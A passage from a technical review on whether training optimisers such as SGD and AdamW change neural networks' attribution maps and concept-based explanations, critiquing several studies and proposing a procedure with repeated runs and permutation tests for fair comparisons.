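Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, compared maps from networks trained with Adam and SGD, using three architectures and three sets of photographs. For each combination of architecture and photograph set, they also trained two networks to resist adversarial changes to the image, each with a different procedure. They then correlated the networks' pixel rankings under six attribution methods. The maps from Adam and SGD were less alike than those from the two adversarially trained networks.

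The study lists only one network for each combination of training method, architecture and dataset, so it can't show whether two SGD networks would have had more similar maps. Except under Grad-CAM, different architectures trained with the same optimiser also had less similar maps than different architectures trained with the same adversarial method. This suggests that low similarity may be common in ordinary training, even between two SGD networks. The Adam and SGD networks also differed in learning rate and sometimes in accuracy. On one dataset, a GoogLeNet reached 86.4% with Adam and 80.1% with SGD. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024), which compares one network fine-tuned with SGD and one with AdamW, has no baseline from repeated runs either.

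Woerl and colleagues trained 30 ResNet18 networks with Adam and another 30 with SGD. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59 with Adam and 0.79 with SGD. They considered these values similar enough to rule out Adam as the source of the noise, which seems right. This is not enough to conclude that SGD produces more consistent explanations, because the learning-rate schedule changed along with the optimiser, the SGD networks were slightly less accurate, and the paper's ratios for ResNet18 networks with varying initial weights range from 0.59 to 0.694.

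With 30 networks from each optimiser, they could also have compared the two average maps, but their study had a different purpose. A difference larger than the variation within each group would have been evidence that the two training procedures lead networks to use different pixels.

### Training choices as treatments

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, treat each training choice like a drug in a medical trial. Let h and h′ be two complete sets of training choices, and let Y_h(x) and E_h(x) be the prediction and the explanation that result from h. The effects of choosing h instead of h′ on input x are

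ITE_Y(x) = Y_h(x) − Y_h′(x) and ITE_E(x) = E_h(x) − E_h′(x)

where ITE stands for individual treatment effect, and the individual is the input. To isolate one choice, such as the optimiser, they compare its value n with each alternative m while holding all the other choices fixed, and then average over those other choices:

E_other [ E_{m≠n} [ Y_{n, other}(x) − Y_{m, other}(x) ] ]

Explanations are whole images, and subtracting one from another pixel by pixel gives a map rather than a single effect. The researchers therefore replace the difference with a kernel distance. A kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two objects are, and the squared distance is k(a, a) − 2·k(a, b) + k(b, b). With their main choice, k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), this becomes

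2 − 2·exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

The distance is 0 for identical maps and approaches 2 for very different ones. If γ = 1, for example, the maps (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) are 0.79 apart. Three other kernels gave similar patterns.

Training enough networks for this would take a lot of computation, so Karimi and colleagues used an existing collection of 30,000 small convolutional networks for each of four image datasets. The networks all had the same architecture and random seed, but their other training settings were chosen at random, including the optimiser, learning rate, activation function, dropout and type of initial weights. For each network, the researchers computed gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM maps, set negative scores to zero and rescaled the maps to between 0 and 1.

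They also sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy, from the worst 20% to the best 1%, and computed the effects within each group. As a reference, they used an artificial explanation that copies the prediction, so its effects match those on the prediction perfectly.

The optimiser's effects on predictions and on explanations both changed from one accuracy group to the next, but they didn't follow the same pattern for any of the four methods. Predictions were more alike among the best networks than in the weaker groups, while explanations varied about as much in both. Over all training choices, the correlation between the effects on predictions and on explanations never rose much above 0.5.

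Across the whole collection, the optimiser affected explanations about as much as other types of training choice did. The study is therefore evidence that explanations respond to training choices in general, rather than to the optimiser in particular.

Training choices can affect an explanation directly or by changing the prediction being explained. To separate these two effects, the researchers shuffled the predictions among the networks, so that each network was used to explain a prediction made by another, and computed the correlations again. The correlation that remains after shuffling approximates the direct effect, and the drop from the original correlation approximates the effect through the prediction. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence was direct. The gap between the four methods and the artificial explanation was larger among the more accurate networks, which the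 researchers find worrying because people are most likely to use those networks.

### Problems with the inference

This conclusion depends on the assumption that explanations should change only when predictions do, which the two-weight example at the start of this section contradicts. Its two runs make identical predictions on all the data but use the features differently, and a faithful attribution has to show that difference. A direct influence of the optimiser on attributions may be a fault of the attribution method or what someone comparing optimisers hopes to find. The study can't distinguish the two because it doesn't test what each network's output depends on.

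The shuffle also has a weakness, because these attribution methods use the prediction only to select which class to explain. On MNIST, the best 1% of networks are 97% to 98% accurate, so they agree on the class of most images, and swapping their predictions changes almost nothing. The prediction will then appear to have little influence on the explanation, whatever the attribution method does. For the artificial explanation, however, a shuffle replaces the whole explanation. This difference probably accounts for some of the growing gap.

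Sorting by accuracy causes a different problem, because accuracy depends on the training choices. Suppose that half of the SGD networks and half of the Adam networks have a high learning rate, and the rest have a low one. Suppose also that SGD works well only with the high rate and Adam only with the low one. The learning rate is independent of the optimiser in the whole collection, but in the most accurate group every SGD network has the high rate and every Adam network has the low one. A difference between their explanations could then come entirely from the learning rate. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence and point out that it changes the question to one about settings that reach a given accuracy. That question may well be more practical, but answering it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

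The networks are also tiny, with 4,970 weights and biases each, fewer than half as many as the ten-feature network described at the beginning. On CIFAR-10, the best 1% of them are only 50% to 57% accurate, while the ResNet-20 networks of Apicella and colleagues reached about 86%. Since depth and width both affect how much gradients vary between runs, the results may not carry over to networks of the size people normally explain.

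The fixed seed is the most serious limitation for comparing optimisers. It makes training repeatable, so the difference between two networks is the exact effect of their training choices for that seed. Another seed could give a different effect, and no two networks in the collection differ only in their seed.

Such twins are even more necessary when a distance replaces the difference, because distances, unlike signed differences, don't cancel when averaged. If the optimiser has no effect on a pixel's score and the score has variance v across networks, the expected squared difference between two networks is 2v, whether or not they share an optimiser. This matters if the distances are computed between individual networks, as the paper's illustrations suggest. Networks that count as matched can still have learning rates several times apart, because the researchers rounded the rates to three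 values. This background variation would make every training choice appear to have a similar effect, so the useful figure is how much larger the distance is between networks with different optimisers than between networks with the same one.

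## Concept measures applied to SGD and AdamW

Pixel scores are hard to average over different photographs, because a pixel that shows an engine in one may show grass in another. Concepts such as "has an engine" avoid this problem, because people can label them in any photograph without looking at the network's predictions. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz, Di Castro and Kolter adapt measures of feature importance for a single input to measure the importance of concepts across many inputs, and use the adapted measures to compare SGD with AdamW.

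The concept measures combine three quantities. For an image x, h(x) is +1 if the network assigns x to the class of interest and −1 if it doesn't. The concept label c(x) ranges from −1 (absent) to +1 (present), and p(x) is the probability of drawing x from the data. The measures use only the network's predictions, so they work on any classifier, even one whose weights are unavailable.

### From three axioms to an average

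The first axiom, linearity over examples, requires the importance M of a concept to be a sum of separate contributions, one for each image:

M = Σ_x m(h(x), c(x), p(x))

How much stripes count in one picture of a zebra can't depend on any other picture.

The second axiom, recursivity, concerns the probabilities. Suppose two images replace a single one, with the same values of h and c and with probabilities p1 and p2 that add up to the original p. M must stay the same, which means that

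m(h, c, p1 + p2) = m(h, c, p1) + m(h, c, p2)

Doubling an image's probability therefore doubles its contribution, and a third of the probability gives a third of the contribution. The same reasoning covers every rational probability, so m is p multiplied by something that depends only on h and c. With s as the name for that factor,

M = Σ_x p(x) · s(h(x), c(x))

Irrational probabilities would need a further assumption, such as continuity. This makes no practical difference, because each of n images in a sample has probability 1/n.

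The third axiom, similarity, requires s to be high when h(x) and c(x) are close and low when they are far apart. Many functions satisfy this, and Feng and colleagues choose the product h(x)·c(x) as a natural one. So the axioms lead to an average over images but don't determine which function of h(x) and c(x) to average.

### Three measures

Different choices of s give three measures:

- **Symmetric:** E[h(x)·c(x)], the share of images where prediction and concept agree minus the share where they disagree.
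- **Class-conditioned:** E[c(x) | h(x) = 1], the average presence of the concept among images that the network assigns to the class.
- **Concept-conditioned:** E[h(x) | c(x) ≥ θ], the average prediction among images where the concept is present. The threshold θ is needed only if the concept has degrees.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, and people have labelled each one for the presence of an engine:

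| | Engine | No engine |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted motorbike | 70 | 30 |
| Any other prediction | 50 | 850 |

The class-conditioned measure is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.40, and the concept-conditioned measure is (70 − 50)/120 = 0.17. The symmetric measure is (920 − 80)/1,000 = 0.84.

The estimator is the average over a sample of labelled images. For a concept that is either present or absent, the estimator's standard error is √((1 − M²)/n), where n is the number of images averaged. With 100 predicted motorbikes, the class-conditioned measure of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.09. On a scale from 0 to 1, which many concept labels use, the same result is 0.70 ± 0.05.

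The measures are hard to interpret without the frequencies of the class and the concept. If engines and motorbike predictions were unrelated but as frequent as in the table, the symmetric measure would still be 0.61, because most images would have neither. The class-conditioned value of 0.40 is informative here only because engines are rare in the whole sample, where c(x) averages −0.76. If 70% of all images had an engine, the value expected by chance would be 0.40.

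The two conditional measures also don't strictly satisfy the first axiom. They divide by the number of images in the class or with the concept, so each image's weight depends on the size of that group. The axiom still holds if p is the distribution within the group. But for the class-conditioned measure, the network's own predictions determine the group, so comparing two networks means averaging over two different sets of images.

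### Necessity and sufficiency

Feng and colleagues interpret the class-conditioned measure as how necessary a concept is for a prediction, since a value of 1 means the network never predicts the class without the concept. They interpret the concept-conditioned measure as how sufficient the concept is, since a value of 1 means the network always predicts the class when the concept is present.

They checked this interpretation on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using the 13 ImageNet classes in the cat family. For predictions such as "Persian cat", the class-conditioned measure was high for the concept "cat family" and low for "wolf", as expected. This is a weak check because every Persian cat belongs to the cat family by definition, so any accurate classifier would give the same result.

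Most work on causality defines necessity and sufficiency by intervention, whereas a frequency among unaltered images involves none. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) define sufficiency as the probability that adding a concept would produce the predicted class in cases where both are absent. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) similarly defines necessity for time series by removing part of the series and checking whether the prediction changes.

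An experiment by Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, shows how much the two approaches can differ. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, on images where 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal ones were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change the prediction. The causal effect of colour, defined as the average output with the concept switched on minus the average output with it switched off, was therefore zero.

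If the classes are equally common and the predictions are correct, all three of Feng and colleagues' measures would give "green" a score of 0.80 for "vertical". Among bars that the network classifies as vertical, 90% are green and 10% are not, and the same percentages hold for the other two measures. The scores correctly describe the predictions, but the network doesn't use colour.

Statistical tests can remove some of these false leads without editing any images. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, distinguish concepts that are related to the prediction from those that still add information once the other concepts are known. For example, a stick may often appear in pictures that a network labels "dog", yet add nothing once the tail and paws are known. Their tests work like a series of bets against the hypothesis that a concept adds nothing. The bettor starts with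 1 unit of wealth and rejects the hypothesis on reaching 20, which keeps the chance of a false positive at or below 5%. In the example with the bars, colour would add nothing once orientation was known, so the test should not reject the hypothesis for colour, provided orientation is on the list of concepts.

Necessity and sufficiency can also rank the same features differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measured both for the features that language models cited when explaining their answers. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 to 0.35 on one task and 0.38 to 0.87 on another, depending on the model. A comparison of optimisers that reports only one measure could therefore miss a difference in the other.

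### The link to TCAV

The best-known concept method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, train a linear classifier to separate images that show a concept from random images by their activations in one layer of the network. The direction v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along v would raise the logit of that class. Even a meaningless set of images yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

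Feng and colleagues prove that a version of TCAV is close to their class-conditioned measure. They replace the share of images with the average rate at which the class score rises along v, and consider only the last layer. The network predicts the class when w·g(x) > θ_h, where g(x) is the image's vector of activations, w holds the weights of the class and all vectors have length 1. The rate is then w·v for every image. The concept's presence in an image is c(x) = g(x)·v. The theorem states that the average of c(x) over the class is within ε of w·v, with high probability, if

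θ_h ≥ 1 − ε²/8

This condition is very restrictive. For an error of at most 0.1, the threshold must be at least 0.99875, so every image in the class must have activations within about 3 degrees of w. The images are then nearly indistinguishable at the last layer, and each concept is present to nearly the same degree in all of them. A class in which 70 images have a clear engine and 30 have none doesn't meet this condition.

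The theorem also requires at least 2·ln(1/δ)/ε² labelled examples for its result to hold with probability 1 − δ. The proof as written would need at least four times as many, but neither number matters, because the threshold condition alone keeps c(x) within ε/2 of w·v for every image in the class. The average of c(x) over those images is therefore also within ε/2 of w·v.

With a realistic threshold, the two quantities can differ widely. Suppose w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and θ_h = 0.7, and every image in the class has the activations (0.8, 0.6). The network uses only the first coordinate, so the TCAV value is 0. The concept is present to the degree 0.6 in every image, so the class-conditioned measure is 0.6. The theorem therefore gives little reason to substitute the class-conditioned measure for TCAV, even though it takes less compute.

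TCAV also has trouble with correlated concepts. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, it gave colour a score of 1.0 even though the network ignored colour. They suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused this. That is plausible, since a classifier can separate green bars from red ones largely by their orientation.

### The link to completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a network's accuracy remains when it can use only a given set of concepts. They train a small network to reconstruct an intermediate layer's activations from the concepts, then feed the reconstruction through the rest of the original network. The completeness score is 1 if the original accuracy is preserved and 0 if accuracy is no better than chance.

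For one concept and one class, both yes-or-no, Feng and colleagues prove that the main term of this score, the best possible accuracy at guessing the prediction from the concept, is

½ + ½ · Σ_ℓ Pr(c = ℓ) · |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]|, with ℓ = +1 and −1

In the table above, the best strategy is to guess "motorbike" when there is an engine and "not a motorbike" otherwise. This is right for 70 + 850 = 920 of the 1,000 images, which matches the formula's 0.92. Always guessing "not a motorbike" is right for 900, so knowing whether there is an engine adds only two percentage points of accuracy.

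The formula can replace training the small network only because a single yes-or-no concept leaves nothing to learn beyond one guess for each value. Yeh and colleagues designed their score for sets of concepts, where combinations matter. Suppose a network predicts a class when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. All three new measures are then 0 for both concepts, as LIME's coefficients were in the same situation.

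### The experiment with SGD and AdamW

To compare optimisers, Feng and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained one copy further with SGD and another with AdamW, each for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They used a-Pascal, a dataset with 6,340 training images, 6,355 test images, 20 classes and human labels for 64 concepts.

| | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, last layer | 0.001 | 0.001 |
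| Learning rate, all other layers | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.01 (default) |
| Test accuracy | 58.46% | 60.26% |

They then compared the class-conditioned measure for "motorbike" with its value over the images whose true label is "motorbike", E[c(x) | y = 1]. In the AdamW network, the measure was too high for "leg" and too low for "engine", while the SGD network's values were closer to those for the true labels. They concluded from this that SGD is the more suitable optimiser for the task, although AdamW was more accurate.

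The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The study reports a single run for each optimiser, with no baseline from repeated runs, and shows only one of the 20 classes. With 64 concepts per class, there are 1,280 class-concept pairs, and about 64 would differ at the 5% significance level even if the optimiser had no effect.

The comparison also has no error bars. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009), which introduced a-Pascal, reports between 150 and 1,000 objects in each class other than people, so the test half may contain as few as about 75 of a given class. If each network labels 100 images as motorbikes and the two sets don't overlap, the difference between two measures near 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.13. Gaps of up to about 0.25 could then come from the choice of test images alone. In practice the sets will overlap, which reduces the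 error, but measuring the reduction would require a paired analysis.

### Mostly a comparison of last layers

With a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, the layers below the last one hardly train. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, as the update rule in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* shows. With 64 images per step, 100 epochs take about 10,000 steps, so a weight could move by about 0.00001 in total. In single precision, PyTorch's default, a change of 10⁻⁹ to a weight larger than about 0.03 is lost to rounding. SGD's steps also depend on the size of the gradient, but with this learning rate they are negligible unless the gradients are enormous.

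The experiment is therefore close to a comparison of two linear classifiers that use the same fixed features. The usual training loss for such classifiers is convex, so without weight decay both optimisers would approach the same lowest loss if they ran long enough with small enough steps. Any difference after 100 epochs comes mainly from weight decay and how far each optimiser has progressed. The experiment can't show whether SGD and AdamW lead a network to learn different features.

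Weight decay probably matters less than one would expect from the settings. AdamW's default of 0.01 is 20 times SGD's 0.0005, but SGD adds the decay to the gradient before applying momentum, as the pseudocode in *No More Adam* (2024) shows. A momentum of 0.9 eventually multiplies the decay's contribution by ten. Over 10,000 steps, decay alone would shrink the last layer's weights by about 10% with AdamW and 5% with SGD.

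The shared learning rate of 0.001 is a bigger problem. AdamW changes each weight by up to about 0.001 per step however small the gradient is, while SGD multiplies the gradient by 0.001, so the SGD network may simply have been less fully trained. *Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) compared SGD with Adam on medical images after tuning both. SGD's best models were slightly more accurate in all but one experiment, but Adam reached its lowest loss about two to three times as fast. An untuned comparison that stops both after the same number of epochs can therefore favour the faster optimiser.

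Both networks were also weak. More than 5,000 of the roughly 12,000 objects in a-Pascal are people, so a classifier that always answered "person" would be right about 40% of the time. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, reached 78.2% accuracy on the same test without training on a-Pascal.

### A record of mistakes

A perfect classifier would label all motorbikes, and only motorbikes, as motorbikes. Its class-conditioned measures would then equal the true values for all 64 concepts, whether it recognised motorbikes by their engines, their wheels or the road beneath them. Any difference from the true values must therefore come from the network's mistakes.

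Suppose that 80% of real motorbikes show an engine and none has a leg, and that everything the networks mistake for a motorbike is a person with visible legs and no engine. Each network labels 100 images as motorbikes:

| | Correct | Share with an engine | Share with a leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90 | 72% | 10% |
| Network B | 70 | 56% | 30% |

Like the AdamW network, network B has too much "leg" and too little "engine", but only because it mistakes more people for motorbikes. Networks A and B might depend on engines to the same degree. Something similar may well have happened in the experiment, because a-Pascal's labels describe a particular object, and motorbikes don't have legs. Some labels might instead refer to a rider, since Farhadi and colleagues warn that properties of nearby objects can appear inside the box drawn around an object.

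A table of which classes each network confuses would show such mistakes directly. It would also let readers weigh them against the overall result, since the AdamW network made about 114 fewer mistakes than the SGD network on the whole test set. Someone who thinks mistaking a person for a motorbike is worse than mistaking a bus for a car could still reasonably prefer SGD, but would need to see the mistakes for all 20 classes first.

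The concept labels also add some noise. Farhadi and colleagues found that two crowd workers gave the same label 84.1% of the time. If workers make independent mistakes at equal rates, each label is wrong about 9% of the time, which would shrink a true measure of 0.40 to about 0.33. Both networks share the same labels, so the noise tends to hide differences between them rather than create them.

Correlated concepts make the results harder to interpret. In a-Pascal, "wheel" and "metallic" have a correlation of 0.71, so a high measure for one nearly guarantees a high measure for the other. In a second set of images collected by Farhadi and colleagues, the correlation is only 0.17. The same network could therefore get quite different measures on the two sets.

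### Where the measures are useful

The measures are a quick way to describe a classifier's mistakes in words. They need one prediction per image and no access to the model, and they can compare models with no layers in common. Feng and colleagues applied them to a logistic regression and a random forest that both reached 87% accuracy. The images that the forest labelled "chair" contained more leather than the images of true chairs did, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

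The researchers also used the measures to improve CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. Images that CLIP labelled "bottle" often contained heads, ears and torsos. For ten classes, the researchers subtracted a small multiple of such irrelevant concepts from the numerical representation of the class text. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.680 to 0.704. The gain in accuracy was less certain. When the size of the correction was learned from labelled images, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.4% with one image per class and rose to 78.4% with 16. This is a better use of the measures than choosing an optimiser, because the researchers could test whether changing the model improved its predictions.

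A lack of concept labels is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Feng and colleagues asked an image-captioning model 11 versions of each question, such as whether the bird in the picture has a wing, and counted the "yes" answers. When they marked a concept as present only if it got more than five, 81% of the labels matched the human ones, and the labels included 77% of the concepts that people had marked as present.

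To find out whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to change that concept in the image, as Goyal and colleagues did with the coloured bars. For photographs, they trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, though such a model can confuse concepts that usually occur together. A concept explanation can also make a testable claim about the network's inner workings. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), testing such a claim requires a substitute model that computes the output from the concepts. The three measures don't provide one, because each treats a single concept in isolation.

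No later study appears to have repeated the SGD and AdamW experiment or responded to it directly. The closest is *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, from November 2026, which trained networks to recognise concepts in images when the training data gave only counts. Many ways of labelling the individual images fit the same counts, so a network can match every count and still get concepts wrong. The study ran SGD and Adam 32 times each, in pairs that started from the same weights, and used a search to choose each optimiser's settings.

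Networks trained with Adam matched all 256 training counts in every run, and those trained with SGD did so in 28 of 32. Whenever both succeeded from the same starting weights, they learned different labellings. Among the successful runs, the networks trained with Adam correctly identified 87.5% of the concepts in new images and those trained with SGD 84.7%, compared with 94.9% for networks trained on the true concept labels. Adam's small lead is better evidence about optimisers than the motorbike result, because it comes from repeated runs and from comparing the networks' concept labels with the correct ones. The two results favour different optimisers, though the tasks were very different.

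## Running a fair comparison of two optimisers

Several of the optimiser comparisons described so far lacked repeated runs or separate tuning for each optimiser, and the one based on concept measures lacked both. The procedure below, which is not an established standard, combines tuning advice from optimiser benchmarks with steps that follow from the known problems with attribution methods and repeated training.

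1. Before computing any attributions, write down a hypothesis about what the networks rely on. "Networks trained with SGD rely more on the background than networks trained with AdamW" could turn out to be false. "The two optimisers give different explanations" hardly could, because any two training runs do.
2. Tune each optimiser separately, with the same number of trials.
3. Train at least five runs with each optimiser, using different random seeds and keeping the data, architecture and augmentation the same.
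4. Match the accuracy of the two groups, or report the gap beside the result.
5. Explain every network on the same inputs, with the same method, output and baseline. For a classifier, the difference between the logits of two fixed classes is a good output. Use inputs that all the networks classify correctly, and report how many others this leaves out.
6. Explain one network twice with new random samples. If the two attributions differ nearly as much as those of separate networks, increase the sampling budget.
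7. Compare the agreement between runs of different optimisers with the agreement between runs of the same optimiser.
8. Repeat the comparison with a second attribution method. If integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline both show a difference, it probably doesn't come from the way one method divides interactions.

### Tuning and matching

An optimiser can look worse only because its settings are slightly off. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that small deviations from the best learning rate could change the validation loss enough to reverse the optimisers' ranking. Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight decay varied markedly between them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including the learning rate and its schedule, the weight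 decay, the batch size and the constants of the running averages.

In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), each optimiser got 50 or 100 tuning trials, depending on the dataset, and each trial used 20% of the full training budget. When the best value of a setting lay at the edge of the search range, the researchers usually widened the range and searched again. They then retrained the best configuration in full with three seeds. Tuning and benchmarking together took about 1,400 hours of graphics processor time.

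Tuning the optimisers separately gives each its own learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison covers these settings as well as the update rules. To find out whether a difference comes from the settings, a researcher can repeat the comparison with each optimiser's second-best configuration.

A single run of each recipe isn't enough to compare even their accuracy. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) compares two ways of setting SGD's momentum. An earlier version attributed a small accuracy gap between them to random seeds, but across five seeds the gap averaged 0.46 percentage points, and the same method was more accurate each time.

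Researchers can match accuracy by stopping both optimisers at the same training loss, but the two may then be at different points in their learning-rate schedules. Training both to the end and reporting any accuracy gap avoids this. With too few runs, a significance test may miss a difference, so a non-significant gap doesn't prove that the groups are equally accurate. Researchers can instead use an equivalence test to check whether the gap lies within a margin they chose in advance.

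### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains five networks with SGD and five with AdamW to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. She computes integrated gradients for 1,000 test images and, for each pair of networks, measures the overlap between their 100 highest-scoring pixels. All the numbers in this example are invented.

There are 10 pairs of SGD runs, 10 pairs of AdamW runs and 25 mixed pairs. On average, two runs of the same optimiser share 62 of their top 100 pixels and two runs of different optimisers share 55, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

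An ordinary significance test on the 45 overlaps would be wrong, because each network appears in nine pairs. One unusual run would lower nine overlaps at once, and the test would count them as nine independent observations. Adding more images doesn't fix this, because the number of training runs limits the evidence about optimisers.

A permutation test deals with this by shuffling the labels of the runs rather than those of the pairs:

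1. Compute the mean overlap within groups minus the mean overlap between groups, here 0.07.
2. Divide the ten runs into two groups of five in every possible way, ignoring which optimiser trained them.
3. Compute the same difference for each division.
4. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, whose difference is at least as large as 0.07.

If the optimiser made no difference, the real division would be no more likely than any other to show a large difference. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, but choosing the other five gives the same two groups, so only 126 divisions are distinct. If three of them reach 0.07, the p-value is 3/126, or 0.024. The smallest possible p-value is 1/126. With three runs of each optimiser there are only ten divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1.

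A researcher may also pair the runs, starting one SGD run and one AdamW run from the same initial weights. This removes some of the noise, but the two runs in a pair then resemble each other for a reason unrelated to the optimiser, so the test can swap labels only within pairs. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 labellings, of which 16 are distinct.

| Runs per optimiser | Smallest p-value, separate starts | Smallest p-value, shared starts |
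|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/35 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/126 | 1/16 |
| 6 | 1/462 | 1/32 |

With shared starts, it therefore takes six pairs of runs to get a p-value below 0.05. The two runs in a pair always get different optimiser labels, so their overlap counts as "between" in every labelling. With five pairs, leaving out these five overlaps makes the "within" and "between" averages easier to compare, because each then covers 20 overlaps.

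A directional hypothesis allows smaller p-values. If each run has a single score, such as the share of the attribution that falls on the background, swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the difference, so all 252 or 32 labellings count separately. The smallest possible p-value in Pasichnyk's rank test for the five pairs of runs was therefore 1/32, or 0.031.

The researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results. If she tries the top 50, 100 and 200 pixels and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value, that p-value is too small. She should also report the agreement within each optimiser separately. An average within-optimiser agreement of 0.62 could come from 0.70 for SGD and 0.54 for AdamW. The agreement of 0.55 between optimisers would then be no lower than the agreement among the AdamW runs alone.

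### A real case with 13 runs each

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, followed much of this procedure for networks that predict how much share prices will fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination, and trained each 13 times. Most combinations had nearly the same error. None of the 66 comparisons passed the equivalence test at a margin of 0.001, but 45 passed at 0.010.

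The researchers then measured the distance between the predictions of two networks on 564,795 held-out examples. Their main ratio divides the average distance between optimisers by the mean of the two distances within optimisers. A stricter version divides by the larger of the two. These are the results for Adam and Muon:

| Architecture | Within Adam | Within Muon | Between | Ratio | Stricter ratio |
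|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 | 1.35 |
| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| LSTM | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

The stricter ratio matters because the main ratio can exceed 1 even when two optimisers lead to the same predictions on average. Suppose one optimiser always produces the same network, and the other produces networks scattered around it. If the scattered networks are each 1 away from the first network and their errors are unrelated, they are about 1.41 away from one another. The distances within the two optimisers are then 0 and 1.41, which average 0.71 and give a ratio of 1.41. Squaring the distances before averaging them would bring the ratio back to 1. For the transformer, the 95% interval of the stricter ratio ran from 0.89 to 1.31, so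 changing the optimiser may have made no more difference than rerunning the training.

Results were clearer when the two optimisers started with the same weights and saw the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, their predictions were then 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those of repeated runs of either optimiser. The exception was again the comparison of Adam and Muon on the transformer.

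SHAP scores showed which past days mattered to the predictions. In LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, the scores were more concentrated on recent days with Adam, while Muon produced a second group of high scores in the middle of the 100-day history. The ratios in the table are for predictions. Computing them for the SHAP scores too would test more directly whether the optimiser changes what a network relies on.

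### Checking the direction of a difference

Low agreement between optimisers doesn't show which features each group of models relies on more. Attributions can suggest an answer, but they have missed shortcuts in tests with planted features. The safest check is to plant a feature in the training data, change it at test time and count how many predictions change.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, did this with handwritten digits. One class was zeros with a small red patch in the top left corner, and the other was ones and twos with a green patch. A network could tell the classes apart by either the digit or the colour. The researchers trained one network with SGD and one with Adam until both reached the same loss, then swapped the colours in the test images. The SGD network classified 66.6% of these images correctly and the Adam network 86%.

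A network that used only the patch would get almost every swapped image wrong, so both networks must have used the digits to some extent. The SGD network depended more on the colour. It also agreed with a simple linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, against 84% for the Adam network. The study reports no spread over repeated runs for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point gap would remain with other seeds.

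The same images could test whether attributions detect the difference. With the average training image as the baseline, the patch should get a larger share of the score in SGD networks. The baseline shouldn't be the same image with the other colour of patch, because only the patch would then differ. By completeness, its attribution would equal the whole change in output, which the swap already measures.

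The theory behind the experiment concerns two classes of points on a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well using only the horizontal coordinate, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster and uses both coordinates.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps learns the vertical line, while sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, learns a bent boundary. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the coordinate with the stronger gradient dominates. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, so the second coordinate also affects the boundary, even though its gradient is weak.

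The proofs assume unlimited data, a two-layer network with fixed output weights and a linear loss, which few people use in practice. In a simulation with limited data and a standard loss, the boundaries looked much as predicted, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

Results on four established datasets were mixed. Each has a shortcut that usually matches the label, such as a water background behind water birds. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of examples where the network does worst, typically one where the shortcut is misleading. These are averages over four runs:

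| Dataset | Average accuracy, SGD | Average accuracy, Adam | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
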